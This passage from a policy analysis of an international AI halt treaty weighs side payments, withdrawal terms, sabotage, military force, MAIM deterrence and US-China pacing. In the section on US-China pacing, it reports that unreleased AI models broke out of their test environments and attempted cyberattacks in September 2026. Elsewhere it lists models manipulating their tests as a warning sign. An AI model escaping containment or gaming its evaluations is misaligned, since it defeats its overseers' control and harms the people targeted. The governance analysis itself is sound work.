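Another kind of bargain would let the leader continue and give everyone else a share of the prize for stopping. Suppose winning is worth 3 on the scale used earlier and the leader offers a laggard a third of the prize, which is worth 1. If the laggard has a 20% chance of winning a race that carries a 20% chance of catastrophe, racing is worth 0.2 × 0.8 × 3 = 0.48 to it. Without a rival, the leader can take more care, so suppose the chance of catastrophe falls to 10%. The offer is then worth 0.9 multiplied by the laggard's confidence that the leader will share the prize, and the laggard should accept if that confidence is above about 53%. A rival level with the leader would have a 50% chance of winning, so racing would be worth 1.2 to it and it would refuse even if the leader were certain to share.

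It is hard to see what would justify 53% confidence that the leader will keep its promise, because it would have to do so after it had won, when nobody could force it to. Treaties, reputation and agreed penalties all work by making a state worse off if it breaks a promise, and Justen points out that a decisive strategic advantage could remove almost all of that harm. Other states may turn down deals they would otherwise want if they merely believe that the leader will gain such an advantage. This problem has no good solution yet.

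Spreading the gains more widely can also make states less willing to sign a halt. Dennis and colleagues argue that sharing could calm a race by making it less bad to lose. That is plausible, since a state that can live with losing has less reason to cut corners. But a better outcome for losers also makes racing more attractive relative to a halt. The two equal rivals in the earlier example valued racing at 0.8 when losing was worth nothing. If losers could expect a share worth 0.6, racing would be worth 1.04 and both would refuse the agreement. The coalition therefore has to reserve the shares for members. Sharing technology can also bring a laggard close enough to the leader that racing looks worthwhile, a risk Dennis and colleagues take from earlier models of AI competition.

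Delivering rewards early is the simplest remedy. North Korea froze its plutonium production in 1994 in return for fuel oil delivered during the freeze and two power reactors due years later. The freeze lasted about eight years, but the deal collapsed in 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. By then the reactors were far behind schedule, and nobody ever finished them. Justen suggests small, reversible steps, in which a state pauses its programme but dismantles it only after the other side has delivered. More speculatively, each side could place money with a third party and forfeit it if it cheats.

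All of these arrangements work better if the state receiving the rewards can still restart its programme. William Spaniel's *Bargaining over the Bomb* (2019), which models nuclear negotiations, argues that rivals can credibly promise a rising state concessions for not building the bomb, because it could still build one if the concessions stopped. An AI agreement that removed every member's ability to resume its programme would protect better against cheating, but states that had been promised rewards would lose this leverage.

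*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes chips whose rules change only when several major states sign the update, so that even a powerful country could not easily abandon its commitments. Aarne and Petrie note that states able to withhold their signatures could use the threat to insist on a fair distribution of benefits. They could also use it to extort the other states. A state that had secretly broken the locks enforcing the rules on its own chips could withhold its signature and let its rivals' chips shut down. The guarantee would not last forever, because a country with its own chip factories could go back to making chips without the locks.

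### How long the agreement lasts and who may leave

Before they sign, governments will look at how they can leave. Finke examined treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate change and the ozone layer, and found none that set out criteria for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. Their exit terms mostly deal with a state that wants to leave early.

An AI halt needs an answer to the first question too, because its members give up large benefits for as long as it lasts. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the limits after AI safety researchers have built up years of success, among other conditions. This doesn't tell a government how long it would be bound. Finke recommends a fixed term of five years, during which a new organisation would work out conditions for raising the compute limit that cover loss of control, catastrophic misuse and severe social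 disruption. If the parties could not agree on the conditions by the end of the term, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it lapse.

Finke leaves the final decision to the parties because fewer states would join if a panel of experts made it, even though the panel might judge the danger more accurately than governments. The weakness of a fixed term is that companies will prepare to race if they expect it to end. They could stockpile chips and lobby against renewal, so the limit might be weakest just before it expires.

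Finke would let individual states withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, a shorter period than in roughly 70% of the 86 agreements in an earlier survey. Four months is the fastest that a frontier data centre has been built so far. If an outsider suddenly acquired enough chips to catch up and began building, the parties could withdraw by the time it finished. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider could build frontier AI.

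MIRI's draft has no end date and makes leaving much harder. A state may withdraw if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, the usual phrase in arms control, but it must give 12 months' notice. In that time it must move its larger chip clusters and chipmaking equipment abroad to a place the Executive Council approves, or make them permanently unusable. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this goes beyond any withdrawal clause they could readily find.

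The two clauses guard against different dangers. A member with 100,000 H100s in a working data centre could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in 23 days. Under Finke's terms, it could have the finished model less than five months after giving notice, whereas under MIRI's it would have no chips left to train on. But if the threat came from a holdout that could build a data centre in four months, MIRI's clause would keep law-abiding members bound for another eight months.

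Easy exit makes signing less risky for a state but means other members can rely less on its commitment. If ten capable members each had a 3% chance of leaving in any year, the chance that all ten remained after five years would be only 22%. Cutting the yearly figure to 0.5% would raise that to 78%. Since a single departure could restart the race, members have good reason to want leaving to be very difficult once they have joined.

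MIRI's clause may keep some states from joining. A member that leaves must give up its chips, while a holdout can't buy new chips but keeps the ones it has. A chip-rich government that thinks it might later change its mind could decide that it is safer never to join. The coalition could reduce this risk by allowing easy withdrawal in the first year or two, before members have consolidated their chips, and applying the stricter terms afterwards. It could also agree in advance to raise the limit for all members if an outsider passed it, so that members could respond without leaving. Both changes would weaken the halt, especially the second, because a single holdout passing the limit would free every member to race.

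A notice period also depends on the departing state's cooperation. In 1993 North Korea gave the three months' notice that the NPT requires, then suspended its withdrawal a day before it took effect. When it left in January 2003, it claimed it owed only the one remaining day. Scher and colleagues mention stronger measures parties could add, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's clusters, and data centres in third countries where the chips of a state that left could be seized. Without such measures, a government determined to race could announce its withdrawal and keep its chips. The draft would leave it open to the same sabotage or military action as a state that had never signed.

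## Sabotage and military force

A government that has refused to sign, or has left the agreement and kept its chips, can go on training models while sanctions slowly take effect. The coalition could then try to stop the training directly, with options ranging from secretly corrupting a training run to bombing a data centre. Unlike sanctions, these could work even if the government never changed its mind.

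### What the MIRI draft would allow

Article XII of MIRI's draft calls these measures Protective Actions. Any party could take them, against a party or a non-party, if it had credible evidence that somebody was developing ASI or about to start. The draft mentions cyber operations, chip seizures and military strikes on AI hardware. MIRI intends these as a last resort. Except in an emergency, parties would first try measures such as economic sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council.

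If one party accused another of cheating, Article XI would give the accused 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the Executive Council then found a violation, it could demand more monitoring, take away hardware, call for sanctions or recommend Protective Actions. Holdouts would get no such chance to respond, although the coalition would usually know less about their projects than about a party's.

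Scher and colleagues would require any use of force to be necessary and proportionate, and would forbid using it to take territory or replace a government. The state using force would have to publish its reasons, targets and conditions for stopping, and other parties would promise not to retaliate. The Executive Council would review each action afterwards, and in the version of *Article XII* on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, it would also report to a conference of all the parties. But since the Council decides by unanimous consent, the United States or China could probably block a finding against itself.

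Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, wrote the book. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, another page on the site, they accept that a ban may require military force. They suggest that a leader who thinks AI has a 95% chance of bringing great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone might take the gamble. They think the true odds are far worse, and that the major powers should make very clear that they would treat any attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to their own lives. If a holdout still went ahead, Yudkowsky and Soares would accept limited military action, or even war if the holdout escalated. Yudkowsky had already written in *Time* in 2023 that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, and to run some risk of a nuclear exchange.

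### Deterrence without a treaty

States may threaten one another's AI projects even without an international agreement. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then running the data company Scale AI.

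They argue that a rival's superintelligence is dangerous whether or not the rival can control it. A rival that can control it may dominate everyone else, and if the rival can't, the AI may kill them. Other states therefore have a strong reason to stop the project before it is finished. They also have the means, because frontier training takes enormous data centres, AI companies have weak security and the chip supply chain is fragile. Each government can work this out, so it expects others to sabotage any bid for superintelligence and doesn't make one.

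Hendrycks and colleagues order the possible responses by severity, from covert sabotage through open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centres to wider hostilities. Starting with the mildest gives the rival a chance to back down. To keep the arrangement stable, they want states to tell each other what they would not tolerate, and to build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

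Under MAIM, the states making the threat can keep developing AI themselves until they alarm their rivals. Under MIRI's draft treaty, they have also stopped at a published limit, so a holdout has less reason to think that they are attacking it to win the race. MAIM is also mostly meant to prevent one state from getting far ahead. A reply defending MAIM, posted under an article by two of its critics, even counts stealing a rival's model as a maiming attack, because theft narrows the gap. MIRI, however, thinks two equally advanced superintelligence projects would be worse than one.

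MAIM's supporters think it can work alongside agreements. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say that its simplest forms need no treaty but that more stable ones include verification and enforcement. They expect states to accept inspections more readily once they can damage each other's projects. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a similar standoff and says the world may end up in it by default. The standoff would be stable only if each side could see what the other was doing and reliably sabotage it.

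The comparison with nuclear deterrence can mislead, because nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation and MAIM on striking first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses the difference as a formula. Suppose a nuclear first strike costs I to launch and succeeds with probability π, and a failed one brings retaliation that costs D. Striking pays only if success is worth more than

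(I + (1 − π)D) / π

With I = 1 and π = 0.9, success has to be worth about 12 if D is 100, and about 112 if D is 1,000. More destructive weapons therefore make a first strike less attractive. In the paper's model of an AGI race, however, the loser can't retaliate, and waiting doesn't prevent a disaster because the rival goes ahead anyway. D then drops out of the calculation, so neither side becomes more cautious even if the danger is enormous.

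That is a good reason to act before a rival finishes, but it assumes that at least two states are racing. If the coalition has halted and one holdout is still building, the holdout's choice largely determines whether a disaster happens. So a holdout that believes in the danger has a reason to stop that it wouldn't have in a race.

### Whether anyone can see the danger line

A threat works only if the other side knows what would trigger it. Hendrycks's example of a trigger is a fleet of thousands of AIs doing AI research with no human help. He expects the fleet to take months to produce superintelligence, and thinks rivals could notice and disrupt it.

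MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that a government that waits until then has almost no margin for error. AI speeds up its developers' work gradually, so there may be no particular day when a project crosses the line. MIRI also finds a circular argument in MAIM. Hendrycks and colleagues say the threat of sabotage would win states the right to inspect each other's projects, but a government can't credibly threaten to respond to something it can't see.

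AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that intelligence agencies would mostly watch chips, compute and data centres, though better algorithms may matter as much. This is why DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025. A government that can't tell whether a rival's project is dangerous might attack a harmless one because waiting could be fatal, and the rival, knowing this, might attack first.

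Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most forecasts put the time from automated research to superintelligence at months or years, which would leave time to respond. They also think deterrence can work when the threshold for retaliation is somewhat vague. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid. But a grid failure would be obvious to everyone, whereas two governments could honestly disagree about whether an AI lab's research was fully automated.

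MIRI would set the threshold much earlier, at advanced chipmaking or the concentration of compute in large data centres. Outsiders can see construction far more easily than they can judge a model's abilities. But states would have to give up more of AI's benefits and, as with any early threshold, the coalition would wrongly accuse more projects.

### Why sabotage alone may not deter

Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, raised a simpler objection to MAIM. A state loses its project whether it halts the work itself or a rival sabotages it, so it might as well carry on.

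Under the participation condition, the chance of sabotage needed to make a state join depends on how the state would fare if stopped. The earlier example assumed that the ambitious state would keep half the value of the agreement if others stopped its project (B = 0.5), and it would then join if it thought they had more than a 65% chance of doing so. The threshold falls to 48% if being stopped would leave the state with nothing (B = 0). If being stopped is no worse than having signed (B = 1), even certain sabotage would leave the state indifferent.

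Strategists distinguish deterrence by denial, which makes a project fail, from deterrence by punishment, which makes the state suffer for trying. MIRI expects that delays alone would not deter a state that hopes to rule the world, so MAIM would shift toward punishment, including attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Such attacks would reduce B but be much more likely to start a war. A treaty can reduce B by milder means, since a holdout that loses its project also lacks the chips and markets that members enjoy.

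Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage is useful even against a state it fails to deter. The state has to spend money on protecting its project, which slows it down. If it also ignores milder attacks and refuses to negotiate, other governments learn about its intentions and can justify stronger action. This is reasonable, but slowing a holdout and preparing for a fight is less than the deterrence MAIM is supposed to provide.

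### Moving, hardening and rebuilding

MIRI thinks sabotage would usually delay a project without ending it. Developers watch training runs closely and can return to an earlier saved copy if somebody corrupts a run. Stuxnet, the malware that the United States and Israel reportedly built to wreck Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably reached only about 11% of the machines it could have. If an attack destroyed 11% of a holdout's 100,000 H100s, a 10^26 FLOP training run would take 26 days instead of 23. Destroying 90% of them would stretch the run to nearly eight months.

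In the war games that MIRI mentions, the American and Chinese players often sabotage each other's AI projects, which slows both. MIRI had not yet seen a game in which spying, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halted AI development, though it says the sample is small.

A determined holdout can also rebuild. If each operation has an 80% chance of stopping the project and the holdout starts again three times, the coalition has to succeed four times in a row. The chance of that is 41%. To keep the overall chance above 65%, each operation would need about a 90% chance of success.

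Iran can replace destroyed centrifuges because it makes its own, but most holdouts could not make their own AI chips. If export controls held, destroying those chips would therefore do more lasting damage than attacks on nuclear programmes have done, and force and chip denial would work far better together than separately. Force would be much less useful once a dangerous model existed. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters fits on a single hard drive, and the engineers who trained it would still know how to train another.

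Critics and supporters of MAIM disagree about how well a state could protect its chips. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney expect that training could move to other sites or spread across many, and that a military project might go underground. Hendrycks and Khoja think that frontier data centres are too big and too hot to bury easily, and that protecting them would slow a state down considerably. Both sides could be right, because a site with a few thousand chips is much easier to bury than one with 100,000.

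Mazarr says in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. This is a strong objection to MAIM between superpowers, but it hardly applies to a mid-sized holdout with two or three large data centres.

### Attacks on nuclear programmes

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that had not yet begun operating. Iraq lost its most obvious route to plutonium and turned to a larger, secret effort to enrich uranium. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that Iraq had only been drifting toward a weapons option before the attack and became determined to have one afterwards. By a common estimate, the programme's staff grew from about 400 to about 7,000. Iraq still had no bomb when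 the Gulf War began in 1991, so the attack may have delayed it somewhat. Defeat in that war and the inspections that followed ended the programme.

Scher and colleagues also cite Operation Desert Fox, in which the United States and Britain bombed Iraq in December 1998 after it had obstructed inspectors. Iraq had already dismantled its nuclear programme by then, so coalition planners can learn more from the bombing about mistaken intelligence than about stopping a weapons programme.

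Israel had a clearer success in Syria in 2007, when it bombed a nearly finished reactor that North Korea had helped to build. Syria never rebuilt it. Israel did not admit to the attack for more than ten years, which made it easier for the Syrian government not to retaliate. Under Article XII, a coalition member would have to explain its attack publicly as soon as security allowed, so it would lose that advantage.

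Iran replaced the centrifuges that Stuxnet broke and continued enriching uranium. In June 2025 Israel bombed many of its nuclear facilities, and nine days later the United States joined in, partly to disable the underground enrichment plant at Fordow. An early American intelligence estimate of the delay was a few months, while the Pentagon said in July that it was closer to two years. Before the strikes, Iran had about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. Afterward it stopped cooperating with the inspectors who could have checked what was left. War broke out again in 2026. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the American strike as a precedent for enforcing a ban. The strike shows that a government will use force to keep a technology from a rival, but a coalition would want a delay of more than a year or two.

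The broadest study of such attacks is *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), by Fuhrmann and the political scientist Sarah Kreps. It covers cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear programme or seriously considered doing so. Attacks were more likely if the two states had fought before, if their foreign policies differed widely, and if the target was highly autocratic. An AI coalition might likewise bomb a data centre in an old enemy's territory but tolerate a similar one in a friendly democracy. Friendly holdouts would then have little reason to take Article XII seriously.

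In *Attacking the Atom* (2011), Kreps and Fuhrmann found cases in which attacks on nuclear facilities had probably slowed a country's nuclear programme, but they doubted that the conditions that favoured those attacks would recur.

### Holdouts with nuclear weapons

Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons when their nuclear sites were attacked. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites before its first nuclear test in 1964 but decided against it. Once a country has a nuclear arsenal, an attacker has to consider how that country might retaliate.

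Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's apparently harmless research, citing *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* by RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash. But Rendall and colleagues don't rule out war. The United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and a government might do so again if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very fast. Even a mistaken fear of losing its deterrent could make a government quick to fire in a crisis.

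Wildeford and Delaney point out that a state can also deter cyberattacks, which may seem a safer option. They say the 2018 American nuclear strategy allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A leader might rather risk a rival getting ASI than risk nuclear war today. A holdout could also get this protection from a nuclear-armed ally, as many American allies do now.

Some researchers would rather reduce the temptation to attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that preventive war is most plausible if the leading state can't credibly promise not to dominate the others. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States might reassure its rivals that it wouldn't use advanced AI to dominate them, though it doesn't claim this is the most promising approach. Mazarr wants the United States and China to renounce attacks on each other's AI projects. He expects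 superintelligence to arrive unevenly and in many small steps, so no single moment would be worth starting a war over. His plan looks much weaker if a project can suddenly accelerate its own progress.

Mazarr would also hide, scatter and harden American AI infrastructure, and Frelinger and Mueller want to deter attacks by making it more resilient. Such measures could well calm a race between two superpowers, since neither could gain much by striking first. But they would be unhelpful for enforcing a halt, because a coalition needs a holdout's data centres to remain visible and easy to damage, and it couldn't keep methods of protecting data centres secret for long.

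### The law on the use of force

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to use or threaten force against one another. The Security Council can authorise force unless a permanent member vetoes it. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". MIRI's Article XII relies on this right and adds that defence against ASI may require acting first.

Lawyers have long disputed how early a state may act in self-defence. On a strict reading of Article 51, the attack must have begun. Many governments, including the American and British ones, also accept self-defence against an imminent attack. They often cite a standard set out by US secretary of state Daniel Webster in the 1840s, after British forces destroyed an American steamboat, the *Caroline*. The standard required the need for self-defence to be "instant, overwhelming", with no other means available and no time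 to deliberate. In 2002 the Bush administration claimed a wider right to act against dangers that were still forming, but most governments rejected that claim.

Israel called its attack on the Osirak reactor self-defence, but the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned it as a clear violation of the UN Charter. The case is the closest precedent for destroying a dangerous technology before it exists, and it weighs against the legality of such an attack.

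Training an AI model would not count as an armed attack on any ordinary reading. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that even supplying weapons to rebels in another country was not an armed attack. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a bid for dominance through ASI could be considered an act of war, and that norms will change as governments grasp the danger. Their prediction about norms may prove right, but current law does not treat such a bid as an act of war.

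The best legal argument for an early strike is that it may be the last chance to prevent the harm. Some governments and lawyers judge whether an attack is imminent partly by asking if the victim could still defend itself later. If nobody could stop a finished ASI, the last chance would come before anyone finished it. But the attacker would have to show that this project was about to produce ASI, which would be very hard because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous. Article XII would go further by allowing a strike on a state that had not started its project but was about to.

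Agreeing to Article XII might give parties a little more legal cover for acting against one another. The African Union's founding treaty, for example, lets the union intervene in a member state to stop genocide. But lawyers disagree about how far states can consent to force in advance, and the UN Charter overrides any treaty that conflicts with it. A holdout has not consented at all, so if a coalition member bombed its data centre, the holdout would have a strong claim to self-defence. The parties' promise not to retaliate would not bind the holdout or any ally that had also stayed out of the agreement.

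A cyber operation that physically destroys machines raises most of the same problems. The law is less settled on operations that only spoil a training run, which is another reason to expect states to try those first. Because a data centre may also serve hospitals and banks, a strike on one could be unlawful even in a lawful war.

### Naming force in the treaty

Most arms control treaties don't mention attacks on states that refuse to comply. Scher and colleagues include them in Article XII because they think that deterrence is central to the agreement and that clear threats deter better. Spelling out the threat also let them add the limits on targets and aims. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly argue that a leader is less likely to force the coalition to fight if he or she knows that it will. The Iranian case suggests that governments will consider attacks whether or not a treaty mentions them,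 so leaving out Article XII would not remove the danger of attacks.

The objection to Article XII is that it also makes force easier to use. One party could act on its own reading of the evidence, which might be as wrong as the American claims about Iraq in 2003, knowing that the others had promised not to punish it. Fuhrmann and Kreps's findings suggest that attackers would most often accuse states they already disliked. The article would also give holdouts good reason to bury their data centres or find a nuclear-armed protector. And if the coalition ignored the first clear breach, its later threats would have little effect.

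A written threat probably lowers the risk of war with a free rider, which might otherwise underestimate the coalition. It does much less to restrain a state that wants to win the race, and it could confirm the fears of one that is racing because it expects an attack. The threat's wording also matters a great deal. Article XII applies to activities "aimed at developing or deploying ASI", so applying it requires judging a government's intentions. A coalition could instead name conduct that outsiders can observe, such as building a data centre above a stated size and refusing to admit inspectors.

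The agreement could also require states other than the attacker to examine the evidence before a strike. But if a holdout with a working data centre could finish its training run before the review ended, the attacker would invoke the exception for emergencies and skip the review. To prevent this, the other states would have to start examining the evidence when the holdout began building the data centre.

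## When the state refusing is the United States or China

MIRI's draft puts the United States and China at the head of the coalition, and most of the pressure it describes comes from them. If one of them refuses, the coalition loses a leader and has to pressure a country that can retaliate. The two countries together have about 82% of the world's AI compute, by Epoch AI's count, so a coalition with neither would control less than a fifth. Each can veto any Security Council order, and nobody could bomb their data centres without risking nuclear war. Each also sells goods that the rest of the world would need years to replace.

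There is not yet a treaty for the United States or China to refuse. But in September 2026, after unreleased AI models had broken out of their test environments and attempted cyberattacks, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for slower development, and neither government welcomed the idea. The companies call it "pacing", or improving models slowly enough for safety work to keep up. Unlike MIRI's halt, under which nobody gets further ahead, a pacing deal lets both countries keep building, so they also have to settle who leads in the meantime.

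### Threatening to slow China down

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) assume that China will not sign a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They want a deal that binds both countries, and they think the United States must be ready to threaten China with "throttling" to get one. Their earlier essays relied on persuasion. *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025) called collaboration the rational American response to Chinese progress, and *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (2025) proposed that the two countries back a single lab.

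Washington's most direct ways to throttle Chinese AI are to withhold chips, rented compute and American models. The participation condition shows how threatening to do so could work. Suppose China gives itself an even chance of winning the race, sees a 20% chance of catastrophe, and values a fair agreement at 1, winning at 3 and losing at 0. Racing is then worth 0.8 × 0.5 × 3 = 1.2, so China refuses a fair agreement. If throttling would cut its chance of winning to 30%, racing is worth only 0.72 and China accepts. But if the deal locked China into second place and was worth only 0.6 to it, China would rather race under throttling than sign. Washington would therefore have to offer fair terms along with the threat.

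It also has to come from a government that wants the deal. In this example, throttling raises the United States' chance of winning to 70%. If the United States valued winning as highly as China does, racing would be worth 1.68 to it, and it would have little reason to stop throttling and sign. China could reasonably suspect that the United States does value winning that highly.

The United States could still restrict China's access to compute much further. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) estimates that in 2027 the compute installed in the United States will be 6 times all the compute available to Chinese firms, or 12 times if the United States strictly enforces against smuggling and remote access and ends H200 sales. By 2030 the ratio could rise to 17 if Chinese chipmaking does badly, or fall to 5 if it does well. The threat of tighter restrictions is therefore likely to give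 the most leverage in the next year or two.

### Amodei's lead and Wagman's warning signs

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes that AI companies give outside evaluators employee-level access, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei cautions that such coordination may not be possible and that compliance will be hard to verify. Bauschard highlights the essay's further condition that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead Chinese projects.

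Amodei thinks an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the danger, but by the measures described earlier, China is only about three to seven months behind. Unless China also slows down or falls further behind, the democracies won't have the time he wants. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models a US-China pause, adds that even a slowdown that preserves the leader's lead shortens the time the follower would later need to catch up.

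In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei says the United States should pursue coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls", and he backs three bills to tighten those controls. He argues that a stop or pause is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first. Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) summarises his answer to the objection that China will carry on, which is that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

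Amodei would use some of the same tools as Goldstein and Salib, but for different ends. Goldstein and Salib propose throttling as a threat, which China could avoid by signing the agreement. Amodei's controls would stay in place whatever China did, and a Chinese official could fairly say that they kept China permanently in second place.

The best argument for keeping the chip controls is that they make cheating easier to deter. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a follower six months behind the leader needs 12 months to catch up in secret during a pause. If it has as much compute as the leader, it needs only 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. More chips are the obvious reward to offer Beijing, but they would make a Chinese breach harder to catch in time.

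*The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposes leaving the ranking out of the negotiations. The two governments would instead agree on warning signs, such as AI doing a fast-growing share of AI research, models getting better at manipulating their tests, or an unusual jump in compute use. If the signs showed danger approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, they would slow or pause specified kinds of development. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and asks only that cheating be detectable and carry enough of a downside to deter it.

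This is probably the easiest of the three proposals to start negotiating, because both governments have reasons to fear losing control of AI. But the leading country would normally encounter the warning signs first, so American labs might have to stop while Chinese labs caught up to the same point. Most of the signs would also appear inside a lab, where a rival can't see them.

The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, publishes lists of countries with weak rules against money laundering. Banks are wary of listed countries, so the lists put pressure on governments without a treaty. But much of that pressure comes from the risk of losing access to American finance, so a similar list for AI would put little pressure on the United States.

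### Rare earths and what followed

China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in motors, missiles and chipmaking equipment. In April 2025, after President Trump raised tariffs, China began requiring licences to export seven of them, and some foreign car plants soon had to stop work. On 29 September the United States extended its export controls to companies at least half owned by firms already on its lists. Ten days later China announced that it would also require licences for five more rare earths, and for foreign-made goods in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the value. Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff. When Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October, each side agreed to suspend its newest measure for a year.

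Kritik Bakis' *America Has Lost Its Leverage Over China* says the deal gave Beijing an effective veto over some American security measures. "Veto" is a strong word, but Washington did become more cautious. According to Just Security's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026), the Trump administration held back new export controls and sanctions over Chinese cyberespionage for fear of upsetting the truce. Rhodium Group had already interpreted Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell its H20 chip to China as an implicit admission that Chinese pressure worked.

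American dealmaking has also made a threat to throttle chip sales harder to believe. In August 2025 the administration let Nvidia and AMD resume some chip sales to China in exchange for 15% of the revenue, after first asking for 20% (Bauerle Danzman, *A Strategy of Extraction*, 2026). The Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that Trump got the Busan truce without offering chips, then approved sales of the better H200 six weeks later, apparently for nothing. After seeing this, a Chinese negotiator might expect to do better by waiting than by signing.

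The November 2026 rule on remote compute is evidence to the contrary. According to Rhodium Group, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, and the Commerce Department issued it days before Trump left to meet Xi in Shenzhen. China did not call off the meeting. This is only one case, and Beijing may still respond. Rhodium Group expects American policy to stay muddled, partly because officials worry about retaliation.

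A threat can work even if the target isn't sure it will be carried out. In the example above, China accepts a fair deal as long as it thinks Washington is at least 42% likely to follow through. But that calculation leaves out the harm retaliation would do to the United States, and a president facing closed car plants may well back down. In September 2026 the two governments extended their trade truce by only two months, according to The Straits Times' *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026).

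China's leverage should fade slowly as other countries open mines and refineries. In 2010, Chinese exports of rare earths to Japan stopped for weeks during a dispute over a fishing boat. Japan then spent years finding other suppliers, but China's share of its supply fell only from about 90% to nearly 60% by 2018. If AGI is only a few years away, the United States can't count on ending its own dependence first.

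### Whether Beijing wants a bargain

China's official reaction to the calls for pacing was hostile. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun warned against "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition". In Qi (2026), *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, an article in the state-run Global Times, telecoms analyst Ma Jihua says that a leader that finds it harder to stay ahead wants everyone else to slow down. In this view, American officials who reject a pause and companies that ask for one are both trying to contain China. A throttling threat would fit that explanation well.

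Several American analysts doubt that China wants a large deal. Brookings' *Why Beijing isn't taking the bait with Trump* (2026) says China is strengthening its long-term position rather than seeking breakthroughs. Sankey (2026), in *Marking Time in U.S.-China Relations*, expected small improvements from Xi's September visit to Washington. The Council on Foreign Relations has published an argument that China is unlikely to make robust AI safety commitments or keep them. At the first official US-China talks on AI, in Geneva in 2024, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent diplomats who wanted export controls lifted.

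The history of arms control also looks different from Beijing. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, the columnist describes telling a Chinese counterpart that the superpowers had needed more than a decade after the Cuban Missile Crisis to build up nuclear coordination, to which the counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

In July 2026 China also launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which Euronews (2026) describes as an alternative to a Western-led pacing effort. Euronews also cites Stanford University's AI Index, which found the best American model only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March. With so small a gap, China has less reason to accept a deal out of weakness.

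None of this proves that China would refuse a fair offer, since nobody has made one. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Leicht and Singer (2026) think the reaction reflects current relations with the United States more than a permanent position. Singer expects it could change if Chinese companies saw signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. Such signs would raise *d* in the inequality, the danger as Beijing sees it, which no American threat can do. Sharing evidence about dangerous incidents might therefore achieve more than throttling, and would be much less likely to provoke retaliation.

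### The United States as the holdout

On 19 November 2026, the day he met Xi in Shenzhen, Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" of AI, according to Bloomberg. Vice President JD Vance was less categorical in a 2025 interview with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat, saying he was unsure whether the United States could pause even if AI became dangerous, because China might not do the same. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that the Chinese wouldn't pause and so America couldn't.

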